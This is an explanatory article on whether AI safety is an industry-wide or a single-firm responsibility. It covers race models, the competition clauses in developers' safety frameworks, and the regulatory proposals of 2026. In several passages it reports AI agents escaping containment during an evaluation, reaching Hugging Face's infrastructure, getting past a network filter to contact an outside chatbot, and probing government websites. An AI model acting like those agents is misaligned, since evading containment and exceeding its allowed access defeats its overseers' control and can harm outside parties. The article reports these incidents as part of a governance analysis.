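# Industry-wide and firm-specific responsibility for AI safety

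## What does it mean to call AI safety an industry's responsibility rather than a firm's?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because people lose control of them. Much of the practical work falls to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They decide how to train a model, which dangers to test for, what safeguards to add, when to release it, and how much to tell outsiders.

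When one of these companies takes too little care or hides a failure, observers tend to blame either the company, which could have done better, or the competition it faces. On the second view, a developer that slows down for safety, or admits a failure of the kind its rivals keep quiet about, may lose ground to them, so careful conduct will stay rare until the same requirements bind everyone. Customers, courts and regulators can deal directly with a company that is at fault, while the natural remedy for competitive pressure is a common rule, meaning any safety or disclosure requirement that applies to several competing developers, whether they agreed on it or the law imposes it. Both explanations can be true of the same failure, in different proportions, which is much of why the dispute is hard to settle.

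### The companies and what they do

Four American companies are at the centre of the argument in late 2026. OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, led by Dario Amodei, makes Claude. Google makes Gemini, and Demis Hassabis runs its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI makes Grok. Mark Zuckerberg's Meta also trains large models, though Zuckerberg does not want to join an "AI OPEC", according to *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* (Hoffman, 2026). An agreement among American firms would not bind the Chinese developers that compete with all of these companies.

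Disclosure is one of the two kinds of conduct at issue. When a developer releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Some test results come from third-party evaluators, which are outside organisations that test the developer's models or inspect its safety practices. When something goes wrong, the developer may also issue an incident report, which describes the failure to the public, an authority or other firms.

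The other is standard-setting, which means deciding which tests a model must go through, what result counts as dangerous, and which safeguards a dangerous result requires. Each developer does much of this for itself, in a published policy called a safety framework. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* explains that Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, requires additional safeguards as models reach specified thresholds of capability and risk. These frameworks differ from firm to firm. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* gives the example of powerful cybersecurity tools, where each provider has its own criteria for who counts as a trusted user and when to cut that user off.

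A developer can publish a fuller system card on its own, but outsiders will struggle to compare system cards without common tests, which no developer can create alone.

### Cause, prevention and answerability

"Responsibility" for a failure can mean having caused it, having been able to prevent it, or having to answer for it by explaining, paying compensation or accepting a penalty. Often one party fits all three descriptions, but in AI they can apply to different parties.

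In the best-known incident of 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped containment during a July evaluation and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI caused this in the sense that it ran the test and the agents were its own. Competition might be a cause further back, if haste explained the weak containment, but showing that would take evidence about why OpenAI built the test as it did. OpenAI was not the only party that could have prevented this. It could have contained its agents better, but an outside evaluator with access to the set-up might also have spotted the weakness, and a government could have required such an inspection. OpenAI is the one that must answer for the incident, because no rival was running those agents.

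Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns against dismissing the incident as one company's failure. He writes that similar though less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if this one had happened to it. His claim is about prevention, and it implies that OpenAI's rivals should repair their own testing arrangements. It does not settle who owes Hugging Face an explanation.

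Calling AI safety the industry's responsibility may mean that competition makes firms careless, that no firm can do enough by itself, or that firms should answer jointly for failures. The first two are factual claims that evidence could count against. The third is a much stronger moral and legal claim, and it does not follow from the other two. A developer under pressure from rivals has still made a choice, and may have to answer for it even if a common rule would have made the better choice easier.

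### Where the decisions can be made

Each firm can make its own safety decisions, firms can set up a body to make them, or lawmakers can make them. De Neufville and Baum (2021), in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, find a similar division in the social-science literature, where the main kinds of solution are private markets, self-organising communities and government regulation. They think no single kind is likely to cover the whole range of AI problems.

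A firm that sets its own safety rules can act quickly and knows its own models best, but it can also change those rules whenever it likes. Under industry self-regulation, firms jointly write their rules and apply them through an organization of their own. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that the three companies are working on such an organization. They are basing it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers and investment firms.

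Governments can bind firms that would not join a voluntary industry group, and they have started to do so, though unevenly. Biometric Update reports that a US government directive in June 2026 required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all users for 18 days. Australia announced in November that it would legislate to require frontier developers operating there to report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and allow independent evaluation. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement did not include a draft bill, a starting date or a definition of which companies the duties would cover.

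The same measure can move from one of these places to another. In September Amodei committed Anthropic, on its own, to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. Altman said OpenAI would do likewise. By November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed these embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. If the measure became law, Anthropic could no longer withdraw it on its own, because only a legislature can repeal a statute.

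### Externalities, free-riding and collective action

The case for common rules borrows three ideas from economics, and a night market with twenty food stalls is enough to explain them.

Suppose one of twenty food stalls in a market saves money by skimping on refrigeration. If a customer falls ill, the customer suffers most of the harm, but the other stalls suffer too, because word spreads that the market is unsafe. Economists call this an externality, meaning a cost or benefit of someone's conduct that falls on others and so does not enter that person's own calculation. A spotless stall creates a beneficial externality by improving the market's reputation for everyone. A stallholder who skimps while benefiting from the reputation earned by the others' cleaning is free-riding. If all twenty do the same, hygiene collapses, visitors stay away, and every stall earns less than it would have if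 all had kept clean. This is a collective action problem, in which each party, acting in its own interest, helps produce a result that all of them like less than one they could have reached together.

A price war among food stalls is a collective action problem for the stallholders, but it benefits diners. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, use price wars to show that problems shared by competitors are often good for the public. Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on restraints of competition, partly to stop them from escaping problems of this kind. The paper gives pollution as an example of a collective action problem that harms the public. AI developers therefore have to show both that competition makes them do things they would all rather avoid and that outsiders are worse off as a result.

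In AI, the externality is the harm a model does to people who neither made it nor bought it. A developer free-rides if it learns from its rivals' incident reports but publishes none. Developers say they also face a collective action problem. According to a lawsuit described in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, leading laboratories signed a statement in July 2026 in which they admitted to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They are well placed to know, but they also have an interest in the claim because it lets each firm blame others for its own haste.

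### Why ordinary incentives may be too weak

Most products are reasonably safe without any agreement among their makers. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, attribute this to incentives from the market, liability law and regulation. *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), OpenAI's summary of the same work, gives the example that few people would pay much for a car without working brakes. A carmaker whose brakes fail may also have to compensate the injured, and a regulator can penalise it. Askell and colleagues claim that AI developers have the same incentives, but weaker ones.

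The market works less well because buyers cannot easily tell how safe a complex neural network is, and so cannot pay more for a safer one. Waiting to see what goes wrong is a poor plan if the failure may be catastrophic or irreversible. Many of the people at risk are also not buyers. When a court system buys software that predicts which defendants will reoffend, the defendants suffer from its biases.

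Liability works poorly for harms that are very diffuse or very large. A gradual loss of trust in what people read online is too diffuse to attribute to one company. A disaster could cost more than any developer or insurer can pay, and a firm that can lose no more than it owns has reason to give too little weight to losses beyond that point.

Regulators need a detailed understanding of the technology. Without it, they may regulate too strictly, too loosely or too slowly, and companies may move to a country with easier rules. Developers' knowledge is limited too, and even a well-meaning firm will spend too little on safety if it is overconfident about its model.

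This argument rests on economic theory, not on measurements of how much care developers take. The paper treats companies as if they cared only about profit in order to examine a kind of worst case, though its authors do not believe this is true. It also assumes at least a moderate advantage in being first, though it acknowledges that latecomers to a market sometimes do better. Its account of regulation is out of date. In 2019 there was little regulation aimed at AI, but by late 2026 California law and the EU's AI Act impose binding duties on developers.

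The paper also discusses why drug companies, which also gain from speed, do not compete by cutting safety. Its most plausible explanation is that regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces together make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. If that is right, the weak incentives for safety in AI come from the current institutions around the technology, which can change.

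### Four positions

Amodei is the most prominent advocate of shared standards. Under his September plan, frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law prevents this. He argues that coordination would let them take time for safety work without giving up commercial advantage.

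Others hold that each firm can and must make its own product safe. The four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini who filed the antitrust suit over the proposed slowdown come closest to saying this in the current dispute. They accept that development needs to slow for safety, but object that Amodei's plan "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability".

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, argues that joint rules by the leading firms amount to a cartel. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he agrees that AI needs guardrails and says the dispute is over who writes them and whose interests they protect. Cohere competes with the companies he accuses, so it has a stake in that dispute, as they do.

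The US senator Bernie Sanders demands "binding international safety rules, not voluntary standards from the industry", CNA reports. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who also argue that voluntary commitments are insufficient. They say countries such as India, Japan and Brazil could make access to their markets conditional on mandatory testing and independent audits.

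These camps overlap more than their rhetoric suggests. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an American Conservative article attacking Amodei, quotes him calling regulation the most effective way to pace development because it reaches companies that are unwilling to cooperate. *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that Gomez, despite his talk of cartels, expects the solutions to come from the public and government in consultation with industry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees wholeheartedly with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

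## Why might every developer take less care than it would like?

A developer can sincerely want to do more safety work than it does and still act sensibly, given what it expects its rivals to do. Economists and philosophers have built several small models of how this happens. The models differ on some important points, including whether an extra competitor makes an AI race more dangerous. A two-firm example is enough to follow most of them.

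### Two firms and a market worth 10

Suppose firms A and B sell competing AI models in a market worth $10 billion a year. Each can be careful and finish its safety tests before release, or be hasty and release early. If both make the same choice, they split the market and take $5 billion each. If only one is hasty, it reaches customers first and takes $8 billion, leaving $2 billion for the careful firm.

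Haste can also cause an accident. The chance is zero if both firms are careful, 20% if one is hasty and 30% if both are. If there is an accident, each firm loses an amount L, whichever of them caused it, because customers lose trust in the whole technology and governments restrict every firm. So a firm's expected result is its share of the market minus the chance of an accident times L.

Suppose L = 10. If B is careful, A gets 5 from being careful and 8 − 2 = 6 from being hasty. If B is hasty, A gets 2 − 2 = 0 from being careful and 5 − 3 = 2 from being hasty. A does better by being hasty in both cases. The same is true for B, so both are hasty and each gets 2, when each would have got 5 if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each firm does better by taking less care whatever the others do, though all would be better off if all took care.

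Now take L = 20. If B is careful, A gets 5 from care and only 4 from haste, so A prefers care. If B is hasty, A gets −2 from care and −1 from haste, so A prefers haste. This is an assurance game, in which each firm prefers care if it is confident the others will be careful, and haste otherwise. (Game theorists also call it a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone.) The outcome is stable if both firms are careful or if both are hasty.

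| Firm A | Firm B | Chance of accident | Results for A and B if L = 10 | Results for A and B if L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0% | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| Hasty | Careful | 20% | 6 and 0 | 4 and −2 |
| Careful | Hasty | 20% | 0 and 6 | −2 and 4 |
| Hasty | Hasty | 30% | 2 and 2 | −1 and −1 |

Haste raises a firm's payoff from market share by 3, whatever its rival does. If the rival is careful, haste also adds 20 percentage points of accident risk, so it is the better choice only if 0.2 × L is less than 3, which means L is below 15. If the rival is hasty, haste adds only 10 points of risk, because the rival has already created most of the danger, so it is the better choice as long as L is below 30. The firms are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma if L is below 15 and in an assurance game if L is between 15 and 30. Above 30, care is better whatever the rival does. With L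 = 40, for example, a careful firm facing a hasty one expects −6, but it would expect −7 if it were hasty too.

### Enforcement, assurance or nothing

With L = 10, a firm that believes its rival's promise to be careful gains 1 by breaking its own, so the promises need enforcement. A penalty of more than 2 for haste would make care the better choice whatever the rival did. That penalty might come from a regulator, a contract or the fear of later retaliation.

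With L = 20, neither firm wants to cheat on a careful rival, so no penalty is necessary. Each firm only has to think the other is at least 50% likely to be careful. This threshold falls as L rises, from 87.5% at L = 16 to about 7% at L = 28. Inspections that let each firm see what the other is doing could be enough. Above L = 30, the firms need neither penalties nor reassurance.

In the same example, whether it helps for one firm to go first depends on L. Suppose A irreversibly commits to being careful. If L = 20, B does best by being careful too, and both get 5. If L = 10, B does best by being hasty, which gets it 6 and leaves A with nothing.

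*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, applies this distinction to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Two sides each choose to build it or pause. If both pause, nothing changes. A side that builds alone either wins the race or causes a catastrophe for everyone. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game once the chance of catastrophe passes 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The post concludes that above the threshold a treaty would not strictly need enforcement, and that the hard part would be verification and assurance.

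The algebra is right, but the answer depends on what the people in charge believe and want. One commenter objected that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might value winning very highly, which would raise the threshold. The two sides may also disagree, and one firm with a low estimate of the danger is enough to stop both from taking care in an assurance game. Suppose A thinks it would lose 10 in an accident and B thinks it would lose 20. A will be hasty whatever B does, and B, knowing this, will be hasty as well.

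These calculations leave out harm to outsiders, because L covers only the firms' own losses from an accident. If an accident also caused other people a loss of 100, their expected loss would be 20 with one hasty firm and 30 with two, but no number in the table would change. The firms in the example prefer the outcome that is safest for the public only because being careful loses them nothing but market share. Suppose safety tests also cost each firm 2, and L is only 5. Then each firm gets 3 if both are careful and 3.5 if both are hasty. Both firms prefer the hasty outcome, so they have no collective action problem, but outsiders still face an expected loss of 30.

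A standard that the firms negotiate to serve their own interests would not fix this. Liability might, because it makes the firms bear outsiders' losses. If a court would make each firm pay 50 after an accident, L would rise from 10 to 60 in the original example, and each firm would do better by taking care, whatever its rival did.

### Five things that make cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues (2019) define a collective action problem loosely enough to include both games. Each party thinks it should defect given what it expects the others to do, though it might cooperate if it expected them to act differently. "Cooperating" here means maintaining an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and the companies can still compete over everything else.

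The paper names five factors that make such cooperation more likely. Four of them correspond to the four results a firm can get in the table, and the other is its confidence in its rival:

- *High trust*: each developer is confident that the others will cooperate. With L = 20, this is the probability that has to reach 50%.
- *Shared upside*: the developers gain a lot if all cooperate. This is the 5 that each firm gets when both are careful.
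- *Low exposure*: a developer that cooperates alone does not lose much. With L = 20, such a firm falls to −2.
- *Low advantage*: a developer gains little by exploiting the others' cooperation. With L = 20, a firm that does so gets 4, less than it would get from care.
- *Shared downside*: everyone loses heavily if nobody cooperates. With L = 20, both firms fall to −1.

Small changes in these numbers can matter a good deal. Suppose some customers are loyal to the careful firm, so that a lone hasty firm takes 7.5 of the market instead of 8. This lowers both exposure and advantage. With L = 20, a firm then needs to think its rival only 25% likely to be careful for care to be the better choice.

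Shared downside is an awkward factor to rely on because it works by making the bad outcome worse. It's also the factor that developers' public warnings about AI might strengthen, if those warnings persuade rivals that an accident would harm the whole industry.

### When only the winner's safety counts

A model of two firms with two choices each is a simplification. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets any number of teams choose any level of safety. The teams compete to build the first true AI, which the paper assumes will be so powerful that only the first one matters.

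Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

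Suppose there are n teams, none of which knows anyone's capability, including its own. They all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/μ. But if it wins, a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n on average. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

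s = μ / (en),

or at total safety if this comes to more than 1.

When μ (how much ability matters in the race) and e (enmity between teams) both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level s of 0.5, so the chance of a disaster is 50%. Five teams choose s = 0.2, and the chance is 80%. Halving enmity eliminates the risk with two teams and lowers it to 60% with five. A higher μ also lowers the risk, because the race then depends more on ability and skipping precautions gains a team little.

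More teams do not always mean more danger in this model. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', only the weaker teams cut safety, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the formulas in the paper give a 3% chance of disaster for two teams and about 1.3% for five. With μ = 1 the usual pattern returns, at 56% for two teams and 72% for five. (Letting teams learn about one another's progress can also raise the risk, which matters for disclosure.)

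Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. Their result depends heavily on the assumption that a losing team's recklessness harms nobody. That may be reasonable for a single decisive invention, but it fits today's AI industry less well, because several developers operate powerful models at the same time and any of them can have an accident.

### When the most reckless firm sets the risk

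Mattias Polborn, an economist at Vanderbilt University, makes the opposite assumption in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In his model, every player develops its own version of a risky technology and decides how tightly to restrict it. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, which helps its owner win a contest against the others. But past some unknown threshold, the technology destroys everybody, so the chance of catastrophe depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions.

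Being stricter than the loosest player makes nobody safer and weakens a player in the contest, so any stricter player loosens its restrictions until it matches the loosest. In any equilibrium where players do not randomise, they all choose the same level of restriction, even if some fear catastrophe far more than others. The player that most wants to win determines which levels are possible, because it is the first to be tempted to loosen its restrictions further.

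In this model, there is always an equilibrium in which every player is as reckless as possible, since one player's restraint is useless if the rest show none. Safer equilibria may also exist, and Polborn focuses on the safest, reasoning that it is a natural one for the players to settle on. This generously assumes that they have solved the assurance problem.

Even so, the risk can be high. Polborn considers a case in which the prize for winning is worth only a tenth of what a player would lose in a catastrophe. If stronger technology gives a moderate advantage, two players accept a 6.7% chance of catastrophe. If a slight lead in technology nearly guarantees a win, they accept about 42%. A single developer would accept less risk because it would have no contest to win.

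Two competitors are the worst case in this model. In the example with a moderate advantage, the risk falls below 5% with five players. As the number of rivals grows, a small increase in recklessness raises a player's chance of winning by less, while a catastrophe remains just as bad for it. Polborn proves this for players who would refuse a 50-50 gamble between winning the prize and a catastrophe, and he reasonably assumes that nearly everyone would refuse.

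### Racing for a prize not worth winning

In the example with L = 20, each firm gets −1 if both are hasty. Each would be better off if the market had never existed, but neither wants to switch to care alone, because that would give it −2. Askell and colleagues noted in 2019 that a race could lead to this kind of outcome. A company might release a system it thinks is worse than no system at all, because it thinks a rival's system would be even worse for the company.

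Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) that the number of firms can determine whether every developer takes less care than it would like. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance that AGI turns out to be catastrophic but delays its arrival.

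If more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value to a firm of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but the firms race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

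This is one explanation for why AI executives warn that the technology could be disastrous while spending billions to build it. They may be sincere about both. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may ask for regulation because common constraints would relieve them of the pressure to sacrifice safety. The model shows that such a request can be honest, but not whether a particular company's is, since a firm might also want rules that hurt its rivals more than itself.

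Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, firms can use the extra money or computing power to work on safety as well as speed, and the risk falls. Above that number, the risk rises. Limiting access to computing power in an industry with few firms could therefore make AGI more dangerous, although it would also delay its arrival. Dziuda suggests that governments might both limit the number of competitors and support those that remain.

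A firm that can convincingly commit to more safety may also lead its rivals to slow down, much as A's commitment does in the example when L = 20. A cautious, publicly funded AGI project could have a similar effect on private firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that these policies can help in some environments.

### Waiting for a rival to go first

Competition can also make firms too slow to release products. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms deciding when to release an AI product that may be unsafe. Each can release it immediately or test it privately for a period first. Only release shows for certain whether the product is safe, because a test may miss a danger. If a released product proves unsafe, the firm pays for the accident and withdraws the product. A firm that launches a safe product first keeps more than half the market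 after its rival enters.

If private tests are perfect, firms learn nothing from an early launch that they could not learn in private. Suppose each product has a 20% chance of being unsafe, a safe product earns 1 per period and an accident costs the firm 5. Launching untested has an expected value of (0.8 × 1) − (0.2 × 5) = −0.2, so the two firms would make the most money between them by waiting.

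Whether the firms wait depends on how much of the market the first mover keeps. Suppose the two periods count equally and the products are similar enough that there is a 72% chance both are safe. If the first mover keeps 80% of the market, launching early gains it 0.72 × 0.3 = 0.216 in the second period, where 0.3 is its share above an even split. That outweighs the loss of 0.2, so each firm launches early whatever the other does. If the first mover keeps only 60%, the gain is 0.072 and both wait.

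At 70% the gain is 0.144, and either both firms wait or both launch. A firm will not launch alone, because it would bear the whole loss of 0.2. But if its rival launches, the two share the market and each has an expected loss of only 0.1, so it prefers to launch too. The paper calls this assurance game a race driven by fear of missing out. The firms can end up launching early even though both would be better off waiting.

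When tests are unreliable, an early launch becomes useful as an experiment. If the two products are also very similar, each firm can learn about its own product by watching what happens to its rival's. The firms' combined profit might be highest if both launched early, but each would rather let the other take the risk, so one or both may hold back. This free-riding could look like caution from outside. As the probability that the products are unsafe rises, the firms first race, then wait for each other, and finally reach a point where an early launch would be unprofitable even if they coordinated.

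The comparison so far is with what would be best for the firms, but Choi and colleagues also consider outsiders. They find that when an accident would do very great harm to society, it is usually best that neither firm launches early. They recommend setting liability so that the ratio of the harm a firm does not pay for to the harm it does pay for equals the ratio of its customers' benefit to its profit. For example, if customers gain twice what the firm earns, the firm should pay for a third of the total harm. This would correct the firms' joint incentives, but they could still race each other. Choi and colleagues conclude that direct regulation such as the EU's AI Act may be justified, because governments have few ways to reduce a first mover's advantage.

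### What the results depend on

All of these models assume that haste brings a competitive reward. If the two firms in the first example split the market evenly whatever they did, neither would have any reason to rush. Askell and colleagues point out that the AI race may have no finish line, and that companies may just keep trying to stay ahead. Such a race still rewards speed when the firms are close together, but a company with a large lead has less reason to trade safety for speed.

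The models also apply only if care slows a firm down or weakens its product. Some safety work improves the product, since an AI system that reliably does what its users ask is both safer and easier to sell. Safety and commercial goals conflict more over work that customers never see, such as testing whether a system could help someone build a weapon. Competition could improve the first kind of safety while eroding the second.

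Nobody has measured the quantities that matter most, such as how much of the market a first mover keeps or how much an accident would harm its rivals. The models show that competition can make firms less careful than they would like. To show that it has done so, we need evidence from experiments and from what developers have done.

The disagreement over the number of competitors stems from different assumptions about when a firm suffers from its own recklessness. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, it suffers only if it wins. With ten equal teams, each can expect to lose nine times out of ten, and in those cases its own lack of precautions does no harm. In Polborn's 2025 model, a reckless firm can bring about a catastrophe even if it would have lost the contest, so having more rivals does not reduce the harm it may suffer from its recklessness. In his later paper with Bueno de Mesquita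 and Dziuda, firms instead divide a limited pool of resources, and the first to arrive gets a reward.

Because the industry already has more than two serious competitors, the source of the danger affects whether AI developers should merge. Mergers would probably reduce the danger if it comes mainly from the first company to reach some decisive capability, but could increase it if it comes from whichever developer is most reckless at the time. In that second case, mergers would do the most harm if they left only two developers.

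## Do developers give up safety measures when rivals do not match them?

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In February, Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind its models, citing competitors' behaviour as a main reason. Later that year, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each held back work or products without waiting for the others to do the same.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

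Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to capability thresholds, in September 2023. One threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was the last edition before the change. It covered the case where a model needed stronger protection against theft, called the ASL-3 Security Standard, before Anthropic could provide it. The company would then not train any other model as capable as that one. If a model already in training became as capable, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

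Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that can dramatically speed up AI research (roughly, by fitting two years of progress into one). It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all competitors with such models can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and if its own safeguards are weaker than theirs.

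Neither promise covers a careless rival that is close behind, which is where a careful firm has most to lose.

Anthropic says it faces a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral restraint "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rival laboratories kept going.

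The strength of this argument depends on what one firm's care achieves when others are careless. In the payoff table earlier, a careful firm with a hasty rival still lowers the chance of an accident from 30% to 20%. In Polborn's model, the firm's care achieves nothing, because the least careful player determines the risk. Anthropic goes further and claims that pausing alone could make the world less safe. That is true only if its research and influence reduce danger by more than its own models add, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of that.

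Competition was only part of the explanation. In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) says that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for later thresholds. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes the highest standard of security for AI models as "currently not possible". If nobody can meet a standard, a developer that has promised to meet it can keep its promise only by stopping development, which would let its competitors get ahead.

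Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It kept the ASL-3 safeguards, which it had activated in May 2025 and had been able to implement alone without an unreasonable burden, but it gave up a promise about future models. This is good evidence that a safety-minded firm was unwilling to commit itself to falling behind, but it doesn't show a firm removing a working safeguard because a rival lacked one.

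Williams and Freund, writing for the AI governance institute GovAI, give the critics' main answer in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They argue that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and could have led others to act. They say that publishing a report that admits the risk is too high, while launching the model anyway, would not have the same effect. On this view, a lone pause might help solve the collective action problem that Anthropic gives as its reason for not promising one. They add that a firm that blames such a problem should push harder for regulation, and could have made more promises that required little sacrifice, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

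Even so, Williams and Freund became more positive about the change. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company wouldn't keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a halt. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, which also covers some models it uses only internally. Williams and Freund welcome this, but note that the company still largely assesses itself.

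Anthropic has since softened the wording a little. In April, it clarified that it remained free to pause even if the policy did not require it. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases outside its listed commitments, which states an intention but leaves the decision with the company.

### Clauses about what rivals do

The old pledge had an exception from the start. Williams and Freund trace it to the first version, which allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version made the exception much broader. In version 2.2 it is in a footnote, and it works as follows:

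1. Another developer passes one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this poses a serious risk to the world.
2. Anthropic reasons that its own models would now add only a small amount of risk, and may decide to lower the safeguards it requires of itself.
3. If it does, it must acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

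The second step relies on marginal risk, which is the danger a firm adds to what already exists. Suppose a rival has released an unprotected model that can help terrorists build a weapon. A second unprotected model adds little danger, because the terrorists can already use the first. The reasoning works less well for accidents. If two models each have an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the second nearly doubles the total chance, from 5% to 9.75%, even though the first is equally dangerous.

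OpenAI and Google DeepMind have had clauses of this kind too. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind was less specific in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, saying only that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. OpenAI's clause may change, since Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company was revising its rules.

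Because OpenAI requires itself to stay more protective than the rival, two firms with the same clause can't keep undercutting each other's safeguards. But the clause would still let every other firm drop to just above the least careful firm's level of protection.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy starts with a lower level of protection and promises more only if competitors do more or Anthropic has a clear lead. Under the old footnote, as Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic started with a high level and could lower it if competitors did less. The change matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing. In that situation the strict rule used to stay in place, but now Anthropic has no duty to delay. The company concedes that in many cases it will lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies.

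In Qi's model of competing releases, voluntary commitments can hold if firms can observe each other's promises and detect when someone breaks them. The paper, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, treats Anthropic's change of policy as the predictable result of a race. Its other example is the "Code Red" that Altman declared at OpenAI in December 2025, after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on key benchmarks. OpenAI then moved resources away from planned products. This shows that OpenAI reacted quickly to a rival, but not that it cut safety work.

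### What firms did alone in 2026

OpenAI held back the most. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. The paused training was meant to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, as it explains in *Path to Astra* (2026).

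A broader pause followed in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got past a network filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

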